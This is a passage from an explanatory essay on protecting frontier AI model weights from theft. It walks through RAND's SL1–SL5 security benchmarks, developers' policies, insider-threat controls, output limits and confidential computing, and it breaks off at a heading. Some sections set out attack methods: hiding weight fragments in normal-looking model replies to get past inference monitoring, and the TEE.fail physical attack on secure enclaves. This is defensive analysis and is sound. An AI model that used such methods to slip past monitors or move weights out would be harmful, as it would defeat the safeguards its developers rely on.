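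The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against "sophisticated actors", which could mean anything from OC3 upwards. The state later amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law. Of the New York, California and European rules, only the European code requires a company to say whom it intends to stop, and none prescribes a RAND level.

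### When rivals do not secure their models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind argue that a company gains little by securing its own model if others don't secure theirs. Google DeepMind says its recommended levels would be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

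How strong this argument is depends on how many companies have the dangerous capability. Suppose that four companies have equally capable models and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, the total falls only to 89 per cent. If all four do so, it falls to 34 per cent. But if only one company has the capability, improving its security cuts the total risk from 50 per cent to 10. (These figures are also invented.)

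The objection is therefore strong when many developers share a capability but weak when a single developer has reached it first. Anthropic's commitment to act when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning, but the commitment is hard to trigger because it requires clear evidence about every competitor. A leading company might only suspect that it is ahead, even though its model would be the one most worth stealing.

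Competition also gives a company a reason to protect its weights. A rival that steals a model capable of automating research may catch up at once, so a theft could destroy the lead the company was moving quickly to keep. Security differs in this way from longer testing before release, which delays the developer while much of the benefit goes to others. Security still slows research, and a company might lose more from the delay than it expected to lose from a theft. That possibility is a reason to compare the two losses, but it doesn't justify waiting until every rival has agreed to act.

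In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, which will make trust and coordination between companies and governments harder. He also points out that Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what safety would take, so presumably Anthropic itself considers anything less inadequate. Anthropic could reply that a promise it expected to break would have been worse. Even so, if each company waits for the others, one must go first, and a company that has withdrawn a promise will find it harder to persuade the rest that it means the next one.

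### Setting the level before the capability arrives

A company has to start building protection before it has proof that a model is dangerous, because secure facilities can take years to build. The proof may also arrive late. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the then-current threshold for automated AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

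By the autumn the uncertainty had grown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

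On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one covered only that model. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry once the threshold is met, but no company could build SL4 protection from scratch in the weeks around such an announcement.

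On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause gives a company more time and prevents customers from misusing the new models. But the weights could still be stolen, because they exist as soon as the company has trained the model.

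Companies can address the problem of timing by leaving a margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical ones to warn it that a model might become dangerous before the next full assessment. This works for protections that a company can add in weeks, such as tighter permissions. It is much less useful for constructing a building, unless the company can set the warning years ahead. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies can't do so with much precision. Its original policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between its current models and a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to justify a precise one.

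A company could instead set the level for the models it expects to have when the facility opens. If that forecast is wrong, it may build for SL4 too early, which wastes money and slows its researchers needlessly, or too late, which risks losing weights it can never get back. This favours starting early on the parts that take longest, even when the forecast is doubtful, and leaving the rest until the capability is closer. Google DeepMind reserves the right to choose specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. That is sensible for software and staff procedures, but by then it would be too late to start on a new data centre.

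## What levels 1 to 3 require

A company can meet most of SL1 to SL3 with software, staff rules and hiring, without designing a new kind of data centre. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. The differences are clearest in research, because researchers need to do more with the weights than customers do. Under RAND's 2024 benchmarks, a researcher fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on new examples, which changes its weights) could work on a full copy on her laptop at SL1 and on a server at SL2. At SL3 she would usually have no copy that she could read.

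| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Mostly a cloud provider's servers | Servers only | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines |
| Login | Password plus a text message or app | Hardware key required | As SL2, with access that expires |
| Security updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 days and 7 days for critical updates |
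| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Review and test attacks by an accredited outside organisation | Continuous testing, plus an elite outside team |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger |

### SL1: ordinary good practice

Most SL1 measures block cheap, common attacks. With multifactor login, a stolen password is not enough to get in. Least privilege gives employees only the access their jobs need, so a thief who takes over a recruiter's account can't open the weights. Installing updates promptly closes flaws that attackers already know about. RAND gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. It had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018.

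A reputable cloud provider supplies guards and controlled buildings that a small company would struggle to match. RAND also advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because a home-made login system is more likely to add a flaw than to remove one.

At SL1, the researcher can easily download the weights after logging in with a password and a code from her phone. The company encrypts the weights in storage, but she has to decrypt them to train the model, and the company trusts her to keep them on work devices. A log records which account opened the files and when. This might help the company identify a thief afterwards, but it would not prevent the theft.

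### SL2: good practice everywhere

An attacker needs only one gap, so SL2 extends the same sort of practice to every device, account and copy of the weights. For example, according to RAND, the breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A company at SL2 refuses access to devices that have missed updates and bans personal use of work devices.

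The main change for the weights is that they stay on servers. The company also has to prevent unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them, since researchers may otherwise leave copies unprotected. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected the practice to decline.

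SL2 also requires the company to keep its encryption keys in a key management system, so someone who steals a disk gets unreadable data. Hardware login keys replace codes sent by text message, which criminals can intercept by getting a phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card. The company keeps its access logs in a system that accepts new entries but no edits, so an intruder can't erase the evidence.

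SL2 also introduces tests by people outside the company, who may notice weaknesses that its own staff have overlooked. The security team sends colleagues fake phishing emails and trains those who fall for them. The company also places hidden text before each user's prompt and trains the model against known attacks. RAND considers measures like these last two less reliable than most of the others because the field is so new.

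The researcher now has to work on a server, which she reaches from the company's internal network or through an encrypted connection from home. If more than a minute or so has passed since she last used her hardware key, she has to use it again before doing anything sensitive. She and the rest of the relevant development team can still read every weight. SL2 would make her easier to catch if she tried to steal the weights, but little in it is designed to stop her.

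In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning to stop at SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, because SL2 doesn't cover syndicates or insiders. The company's current recommendation, level 2+, is partly a response to this criticism. Some developers may already have most of SL2 in place. RAND noted in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights that the measures at lower levels closely match practices most frontier developers might already follow.

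### SL3: assume the attacker is already inside

RAND advises companies at security level 3 (SL3) to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, because a crime syndicate may spend longer studying a system than the people who built it, and an insider starts with a working login. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders, because limiting what a researcher can do limits anyone who has taken over her laptop.

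The company first reduces the number of places where an attacker could try to get in. It keeps the weights in a few locations, on machines that it doesn't share with other organisations or less secure software. Anyone walking from a public area to those machines has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards search the premises often for intruders (hourly, in RAND's example) and less often for hidden devices.

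No outside service may have access to the weights. Suppliers who could reach other sensitive material need security as good as the company's own. RAND extends this concern to air conditioners, citing coverage of the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, which drew attention to heating and cooling systems that outsiders can reach over a network.

Software enforces the rules wherever possible, so that nobody has to remember them. RAND gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military (".mil") that went to addresses in Mali (".ml"). A filter could block such emails every time, whereas telling people to type carefully is a weak defence.

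### Using the weights without reading them

SL3's most distinctive measure stops even authorised staff from opening the weights as a file. They have to use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds of interface but leaves security teams free to reject them or add others.

The narrowest kind offers only a few functions, which the security team has checked for ways to extract the weights. Customers, for instance, would send text and get text back. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions, which work roughly as follows:

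1. The researcher sends her example as x, a set of numbers representing the text.
2. The server runs the model and returns y, the results from its final layer.
3. She calculates an error, L, which measures how far y is from the result she wants.
4. She sends back ∂L/∂y, which describes how the error would change if each number in y changed slightly.
5. The server works backwards through the model and returns ∂L/∂x, the same information about her input.

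RAND doesn't explain where the weights would change during this exchange. The change would have to happen on the server, because the researcher never receives the weights.

Checking such functions takes care, because even one that returns a single weight at a time would let a user copy all the weights by calling it once for each. Letting her choose any formula for the error is also dangerous. She could define the "error" as the value of a single weight, read the answer and repeat this for every other weight.

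Some research doesn't fit a fixed set of functions. The second kind of interface therefore lets the researcher run any code she likes on the server but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests that the total might stay below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. In one example, the server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. (RAND describes the limit as about 100 bits per second, but it works out at about 100 bytes, eight times as much.)

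RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. But a thief may not need all of it, because a copy that stores each weight in four bits can still perform decently, and part of a model might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the stored file. This cuts the time to about eight years, which is still slow enough to make the theft unattractive.

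The quota works much less well against someone who controls many accounts. RAND suggests a limit of 50 accounts in one passage and 100 people in another. Fifty accounts could remove 50 gigabytes a month, enough to take the useful tenth of the model in two months. Over a year they could remove 600 gigabytes, or 60 per cent of the full file, while RAND proposes a total of 1 per cent. A company should therefore fix the total first and divide it among its researchers. With a one-terabyte model and 50 researchers, each would get about 17 megabytes a month. That is plenty for written results but very little for researchers who need to save large amounts of data from inside the model.

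The third option has no output limit. The researcher works on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. She can read the weights freely because she can leave with only what she remembers or writes on paper. This option suits the most flexible research, but it is expensive, and RAND warns that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

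The researcher can still work from her desk if her project fits the narrow functions. But finding out why her model behaves strangely after fine-tuning may be harder, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside are often built for full access to the weights and don't satisfy any of the three options. She might have to rewrite her tools or book time in the isolated room.

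### How many people may have access

Under SL3, at most 100 people can have output-restricted access, 50 can have access to the isolated network and 20 can make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. At least two people have to approve a change to sensitive code, and the security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people each time, including a senior executive.

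Requiring several people to approve each copy reduces the number of potential thieves and also means that a thief needs a colleague's approval. In Nevo's invented example, a chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each employee. If 20 people can make copies and each decides independently, the chance that at least one would steal the weights is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The chance that at least two would is only 6 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other and get a copy past the executive. But one persuasive thief could recruit a colleague, and a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it. RAND also warns that the rule is worthless if someone can bypass it, for instance by editing the files directly.

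The experts disagreed about these numbers more than about most of SL3. Some told RAND that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND replies that better interfaces make the choice less painful, because people can work without the kind of access that makes theft easy. This seems right for researchers who use the narrow functions, but it doesn't help with the 20 people who can make copies, and the case for keeping that group very small is strong.

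The experts also disagreed about limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both may be partly right, since a limit that a researcher whose results are written would never notice could stop another researcher's project.

The remaining disagreements were smaller. Some experts wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter or looser overall, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most, so a company that can afford only half of them gets little guidance on which to choose.

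### Watching for thieves and testing the defences

SL3 requires an insider threat programme, a set of measures to deter and detect employees who might steal. The company checks the background of everyone it hires and screens people with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with them. It also trains staff to report colleagues who behave suspiciously. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worth encouraging, but in most cases apparently nobody noticed anything in time.

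Anomaly detection software looks for signs that people miss by comparing current activity with normal patterns. It raises an alarm when, for example, a connection lasts unusually long or the model produces large amounts of output that no human could read. It also has to combine activity across sessions and accounts, because a careful thief will spread the work across them. The system also monitors customers, who might try to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The company limits how fast each customer can query the model and blocks patterns that look like distillation.

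SL3 also includes honeypots, which are traps for intruders. The company might put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use. If anyone opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Many experts doubted that honeypots work, but a honeypot is a cheap addition, provided that nobody counts it as one of the main defences.

An outside red team, a group hired to attack the company, tests all of these measures. At SL3, the team should be able to imitate a serious criminal group and have enough money for complicated attacks. The company gives it the system's design and code, along with an employee's login, because a real insider would have the login and a patient criminal group might work out much of the design. A team that had to start from nothing might spend its whole budget getting in and never test the interface to the weights.

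SL3 also requires two independent security layers, which are defences that an attacker has to defeat separately. The red team tests each layer by itself. If either fails, the company counts the whole system as failed, even if the other would have stopped the theft. Suppose one layer is the interface and the other is an output limit on a separate machine. A zero-day in the interface might let an attacker read the weights, but the attacker would still have to get them past the limit. The layers are independent only if no single flaw or stolen administrator login can compromise both.

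A company can adopt many of these measures and still aim lower than SL3. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses an AI lab that has hardware login keys, anomaly detection and approval by several people for its most sensitive assets. The lab's security is meant to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders. The lab also limits how fast employees' devices can send data out, which would slow down someone copying weights through a laptop but would do little by itself against an insider who could move them directly from one server to another.

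### RAND's 2026 standard for SL3

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed a more formal version of SL3. This version has 262 controls, adapted from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue, to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

The most visible change is in the form. The 2024 report grouped its measures under its own AI-specific headings and stressed that they were not a standard. It had about 100 measures for SL1 to SL3 together. The new version has about two and a half times as many, but it isn't necessarily that much more demanding, because some of the old measures incorporated entire documents. One was NIST SP 800-171, which covers contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. Another was Level 3 of the Defense Department's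 certification scheme for contractors (CMMC), which the department was still writing in 2024. The Level 3 requirements now exist, and Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches them to another catalogue of controls.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) had already named SP 800-53's set of controls for high-impact systems as one suitable starting point for protecting weights. It also pointed to NIST's published mappings between SP 800-53 and related standards. A company that already follows one of those standards can use the mappings to see what it has left to do, which is harder with a list that RAND wrote from scratch.

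The catalogue's disadvantage is that its controls have to suit almost any organisation, so many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. *System and Services Acquisition (SA)*, published by FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the official wording of one part of the catalogue. The first control in that part requires an organisation to "develop, document, and disseminate" a policy on buying systems and services to "organization-defined personnel or roles". Another control, SC-28, covers the protection of stored information, and a company has to specify which information.

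When a control leaves a value open, an AI company could set it strictly or loosely. A limit on how many people can access the weights is strong at 20 people and nearly useless at 2,000. The 2024 benchmark was unusually specific about such values, so a company that adopts the new controls would benefit from consulting the old numbers as well.

General controls can also miss equipment that few other organisations have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that companies start from the high-impact set too, but record where the networks that link AI chips need substitute controls.

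The figure of 31 attack vectors is close to what the 2024 scores would suggest. RAND listed 38 vectors then and rated eight of them as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers, which leaves at most 30 for SL3 to address. Since the new figure is higher, RAND must have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off, so the 2024 scores are not an exact guide to what the 2026 standard covers.

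The estimate of six to 12 months is a design goal, and how realistic it is depends on where a company starts. A company that still keeps weights on laptops has far more to do than one that has fully implemented SL2, which already has its weights on servers and its logs in order. Hiring could also take a long time. Under the 2024 benchmark, a company with 4,000 employees would need a security team of 200, including at least one person with direct experience of attacks by groups with state-level capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that closing the gaps in general would take substantial investment in equipment, staff and buildings.

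Much of the burden of SL3 would be slower research, as people wait for approvals and rebuild their tools. A short, staged programme makes that slowdown easier to accept, especially if the company begins with measures its researchers will hardly notice.

### What SL3 leaves open

A company that stops at SL3 is still exposed to capable states. An intelligence service might, for example, try to get its own candidate hired. SL3's background checks might catch an applicant with a suspicious past, but the service can choose someone without one or invent a past that passes the checks.

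SL3 also relies heavily on software to protect the weights. The interfaces and most of the output limits run on ordinary machines, and the benchmark doesn't require the company to keep the weights encrypted while the model is using them, so someone who takes full control of such a machine could read the weights from its memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. RAND's two layers are meant to withstand an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day, but a state may have a large stock of them and use several in one operation.

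## What level 4 requires

A company needs SL4 if it expects to be a target of a state intelligence service's routine operations. Such a service could take over even the servers that run security software, so RAND advises companies at this level to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An intruder who controls a machine can change any rule its software enforces, but a slow cable would still limit how fast the intruder could send data.

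### Isolating the weights

RAND's 2024 benchmark requires every copy of the weights to be inside a "protected setup" that is physically separate from everything else. The setup can be one server or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, even traffic to the company's own offices counts as leaving the setup.

Requests to use the model pass through specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs and accept only a few simple commands. The company also removes anything else in the machines that could communicate, including cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and removes unused USB ports or fills them with epoxy. People and digital systems guard every route to the machines, so even two employees acting together can't reach them without further approval. Nobody may take a phone or laptop near them.

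Some equipment leaks information through the signals it gives off. SL4 requires protection against only the simplest attacks that exploit these signals, for example by keeping the machines away from untrusted devices and from thin walls shared with strangers. The company therefore needs at least a room of its own. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though a provider might offer a custom arrangement.

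Monitoring also becomes stricter. Logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. Every communication must match one of a small set of known uses, and any that doesn't triggers an alarm.

### How fast the weights could leave

SL3 limits output from some interfaces to the weights. SL4 applies a limit to every connection out of the protected setup and enforces it in hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables. The time needed to copy a model is

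t = 8S / R

where S is its size in bytes and R is the output rate in bits per second. The table gives the results for a one-terabyte model. The last column assumes, as RAND advises for SL3, that a thief may need only a tenth of the file.

| Output rate | Whole model | Useful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the model's size a year | 20 years | 2 years |

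RAND gives the 5 per cent limit as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. For this model, the limit is about 12.7 kilobits a second. One megabit a second, though slow by modern standards, is about 79 times that.

A company with many copies of a model also has to limit their combined output. If it had 20 protected setups and each could release 5 per cent of the model a year, an attacker who controlled them all could take a different 5 per cent from each and have the whole model within a year.

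The limit suits a site that only stores weights or trains models, but it conflicts with selling access to them. At about six bytes a word, 12.7 kilobits a second is roughly 260 words a second. That would serve about 65 people if each read four words a second, and a popular service has far more users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day, whereas the limit would let out 137 megabytes. A company could exempt its public service and keep the limit everywhere else, but a thief would then go after the copies that serve the public.

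Rinberg and colleagues tried to make a high-volume service safer without cutting its output. They considered an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in replies that look normal. In their scheme, a separate server re-runs a random sample of requests and measures how likely the real model was to give each reply. This takes less computation than generating the replies, because the server can check a whole reply in one pass.

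In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the scheme limited the attacker to using less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the replies, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day, a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This is a large improvement, but 0.5 per cent of a terabyte is still five gigabytes a day, about 36 times what RAND's limit would allow. At that rate the useful tenth of the model would be gone in 20 days. The result also depends on several assumptions:

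- The attacker has no other way to get data out and no unrestricted physical access to the hardware.
- Every reply corresponds to a real request, and nobody can secretly alter the logs.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the second server will check.
- The second server is itself secure.

The last assumption is demanding, because an attacker who can take over the first server will probably try the second. But the second server is easier to defend because it doesn't need to answer customers quickly and can stay almost entirely cut off from other networks. Finding suspicious replies stops a theft only if the company blocks them or responds in time.

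### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

SL3 leaves the weights readable in a server's memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by isolating the program and its data from the rest of the machine. On current hardware it works roughly as follows:

1. The server's main processor creates a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts this area with keys that the machine's operating system never has.
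2. The AI chip starts in its own confidential mode and sets up an encrypted link to the protected area.
3. Both produce signed reports that identify the hardware and the software loaded at launch. This is called attestation.
4. The company, or a system acting for it, checks the signatures against the manufacturers' and the software against the approved version.
5. If everything matches, the chip releases the keys for the session. The approved program then decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.
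6. The model runs, and only its answers should leave.

Attestation is evidence that genuine hardware loaded a particular program, but not that the program is safe. An approved program that hands over the weights on request would still pass the check. RAND therefore requires the company to audit the program and make sure it can output only the model's response. The key to the weights must also never leave the trusted environment.

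RAND's remaining condition is protection against physical attacks. AI chips did not offer this in 2024. The need for it became clearer in 2025, when researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker places a device between a computer's processor and its memory to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted environments. The attacker can also obtain attestation keys and use them to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. With such keys, an unprotected machine could pass the AI company's checks and receive the weights.

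The TEE.fail attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, but the attacker also has to compromise the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That requirement would stop most thieves, though perhaps not a state service that can bribe a technician and has a stock of zero-days. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. The weakness is partly the result of a design choice. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have favoured low overhead over resistance to physical attacks. Their encryption method can protect terabytes of memory, but TEE.fail exploits the fact that it encrypts identical data identically.

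### What AI chips offer in 2026

In mid-2024 RAND called confidential computing on AI chips "nascent and not production-ready", although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step. The technology has since become much more practical. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 chips left both their own memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

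Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with confidential mode on and off. With good settings, confidential mode reduced the rate at which models answered users by about 1 to 3 per cent. With poor settings, the reduction was 30 to 40 per cent, mainly because each command sent to the chip took at least 12 millionths of a second longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the server sent the commands separately, but 4 per cent longer when it bundled them.

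Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because the chips exchange a lot of data and have to encrypt all of it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but their comparison is fair because they changed only the confidential setting. They assumed the setting was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the weights in the chip's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say it does, and *Confidential LLM Inference* says the same. But *CloakLM* (2026) says the chip only controls which programs can read that memory and stores the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. A company that aims for SL4 should get a definite answer from the manufacturer, since access control does little against someone who can read the memory directly.

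The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 AI chips and 36 main processors in one rack, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection between them. This encryption lets a company protect a model too large for one server. It is still unclear whether the hardware would withstand someone who opens the rack, so the guards and locked rooms remain essential.

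### Reviews, investors and zero-days

A state service can also attack through the company's staff and owners. If it took over several employees' laptops, it could use one overnight to propose a change to the code that controls access to the weights, and another to approve it. SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, which gives other people time to notice the change and block it, provided somebody reads the proposals.

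Employees with direct access to the weights go through a programme modelled on the US government's for people who handle nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. Staff also need instructions for reporting a senior colleague to someone outside the company, such as the FBI.

Investors need vetting because they can pressure the people who set security policy. RAND gives attacks that use leverage over an organisation a feasibility score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 but 3 for OC4. An investor with ties to a foreign government might push for a partnership that gives outsiders access. RAND suggests using the US government's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence to identify which roles and relationships to check. Vetting may cost the company money it needs for computing power, and it won't catch an investor who comes under pressure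 later.

The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have worked on state-level attacks. It must also include experts who can discover important zero-days, so that the company can find some flaws before a state uses them. Even OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt connections, had 21 serious flaws reported over nine years, by RAND's count. No team could find every flaw in everything the company runs, so SL4 first requires the company to reduce its critical software to an amount that people can check by hand.

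Because some flaws will remain, SL4 doubles the number of independent security layers from two to four. If each layer stopped four attacks in five and the layers were independent, fewer than one attack in 600 would get through all four. But independence is hard to achieve. RAND counts a layer only if it would hold after every other layer had failed completely. Confidential computing that is vulnerable to physical attack would not count, for example, because an intruder who got past the guards could defeat it.

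### What SL4 would cost researchers

The researcher who wants to fine-tune a model would quickly notice the change from SL3. She might wait a day for a small change to the access code, and she would have to leave her phone outside to work near the machines. For sensitive work, she would use a device with far fewer functions than an ordinary laptop. Some of her software might be unavailable. RAND expects that popular platforms for building AI models would fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. The company would have to secure those platforms, with great effort, or write its own.

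Confidential computing adds problems that the speed measurements don't capture. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because the tools could leak protected data. An engineer can use them on an unprotected machine with a harmless model, but the results may not match those on the protected machine.

The security team can veto changes to products and working practices, even commercially important ones. RAND calls this "unreasonable" power. A chief executive might accept it for a model that could automate AI research but struggle to justify it for one that competitors already match.

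### Where the experts disagreed

RAND found that the measures most harmful to productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial. The experts who thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker have a reasonable case. SL3 closes the basic gaps behind many breaches, and even a state would have to get past narrow interfaces and two layers of defence. Each further restriction also slows the company and gives staff a reason to look for ways around it.

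Past breaches give some support to those at the other extreme, who thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the victims, and reports that states have used new kinds of attack years before anyone else discovered them. But successful attacks don't show how many others failed. Even if OC5 operations always succeeded, SL4 could still be worth having, because it is meant to stop only most routine operations.

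Much of this dispute depends on how many zero-days a state would use in a routine theft. Two layers may be enough if it would use only one, but the case for four is strong if it would use several. The experts disagreed widely on whether attackers have access to zero-days on that scale, and public evidence isn't enough to settle the question. RAND's average scores support going beyond SL3, since such access was rated much more feasible for OC4 than for OC3.

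The argument for limiting access to the low tens of people is also stronger at SL4, because a state can approach many employees with bribes or threats. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access had an independent 1 in 100 chance of giving in. An intelligence service that approached all of them would have a 63 per cent chance of recruiting at least one if 100 people had access, and an 18 per cent chance if 20 did. But a large research programme may need more than 20 people to work closely with a model.

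RAND's SL4 benchmark relies on restricted interfaces rather than changing the numbers from SL3. A hardware limit on output now backs up those interfaces, but it doesn't protect against the few people who can change the limit.

Disagreements about output limits arise mostly because sites have different uses. A hardware limit causes little disruption at a site that only stores weights, but a limit low enough to stop a theft would severely disrupt a public service. RAND warns that limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Even at a storage site limited to one megabit a second, a ten-gigabyte model could be stolen in less than a day.

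## What level 5 requires and whether it can be built

RAND (2024) concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. Even a system that fully met SL5 would have only a plausible defence against the strongest states' top-priority operations.

Reaching SL5 was mostly an engineering problem, since RAND had left out measures that needed novel research or might prove impossible. But RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Several of the SL5 measures still needed development before a company could install them.

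### What RAND adds at SL5

The main additions to the SL4 benchmark are:

| Area | Addition |
|---|---|
| Network | No outside connection for the weights, except for copies that serve customers |
| Overall standard | Protection equivalent to US government rules for top secret, compartmented intelligence |
| Hardware | Mathematical proof that key components behave as designed |
| Suppliers | Software and hardware only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source |
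| Leaked signals | Added noise and delays, and the same response time for every request |
| Encryption keys | No other way to reach the weights if the company loses the key |
| People | Supervision for everyone with access, and personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |
| Defences | Eight independent layers, up from four |

Several of these measures would make daily use difficult. A fixed response time stops an attacker from learning about the model by timing it, but quick answers then take as long as slow ones. Losing the key to a copy of the weights makes that copy useless. If a critical service fails, engineers aren't allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault, because RAND puts security ahead of keeping the service running.

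The supplier rule is hardest to follow for AI chips. Few AI companies design their own, and even those that do depend on outside factories. Lisa Thiergart, who leads a group working on SL5, said in her 2025 talk *Security* that the industry has no time to bring its supply chain onshore and will need other controls to compensate.

If eight independent layers of security each stopped four attacks in five, about one attack in 390,000 would get through. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker has recruited someone who can switch off every layer, the overall chance of a theft is about 1 per cent, however many layers the company adds.

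RAND exempted the copies of the model that serve customers from full isolation and said that securing them needed more research and development. It suggested building something like a hardware security module, a sealed device that stores encryption keys and uses them for a few operations without revealing them. The AI version would hold the weights and release only the model's answers.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

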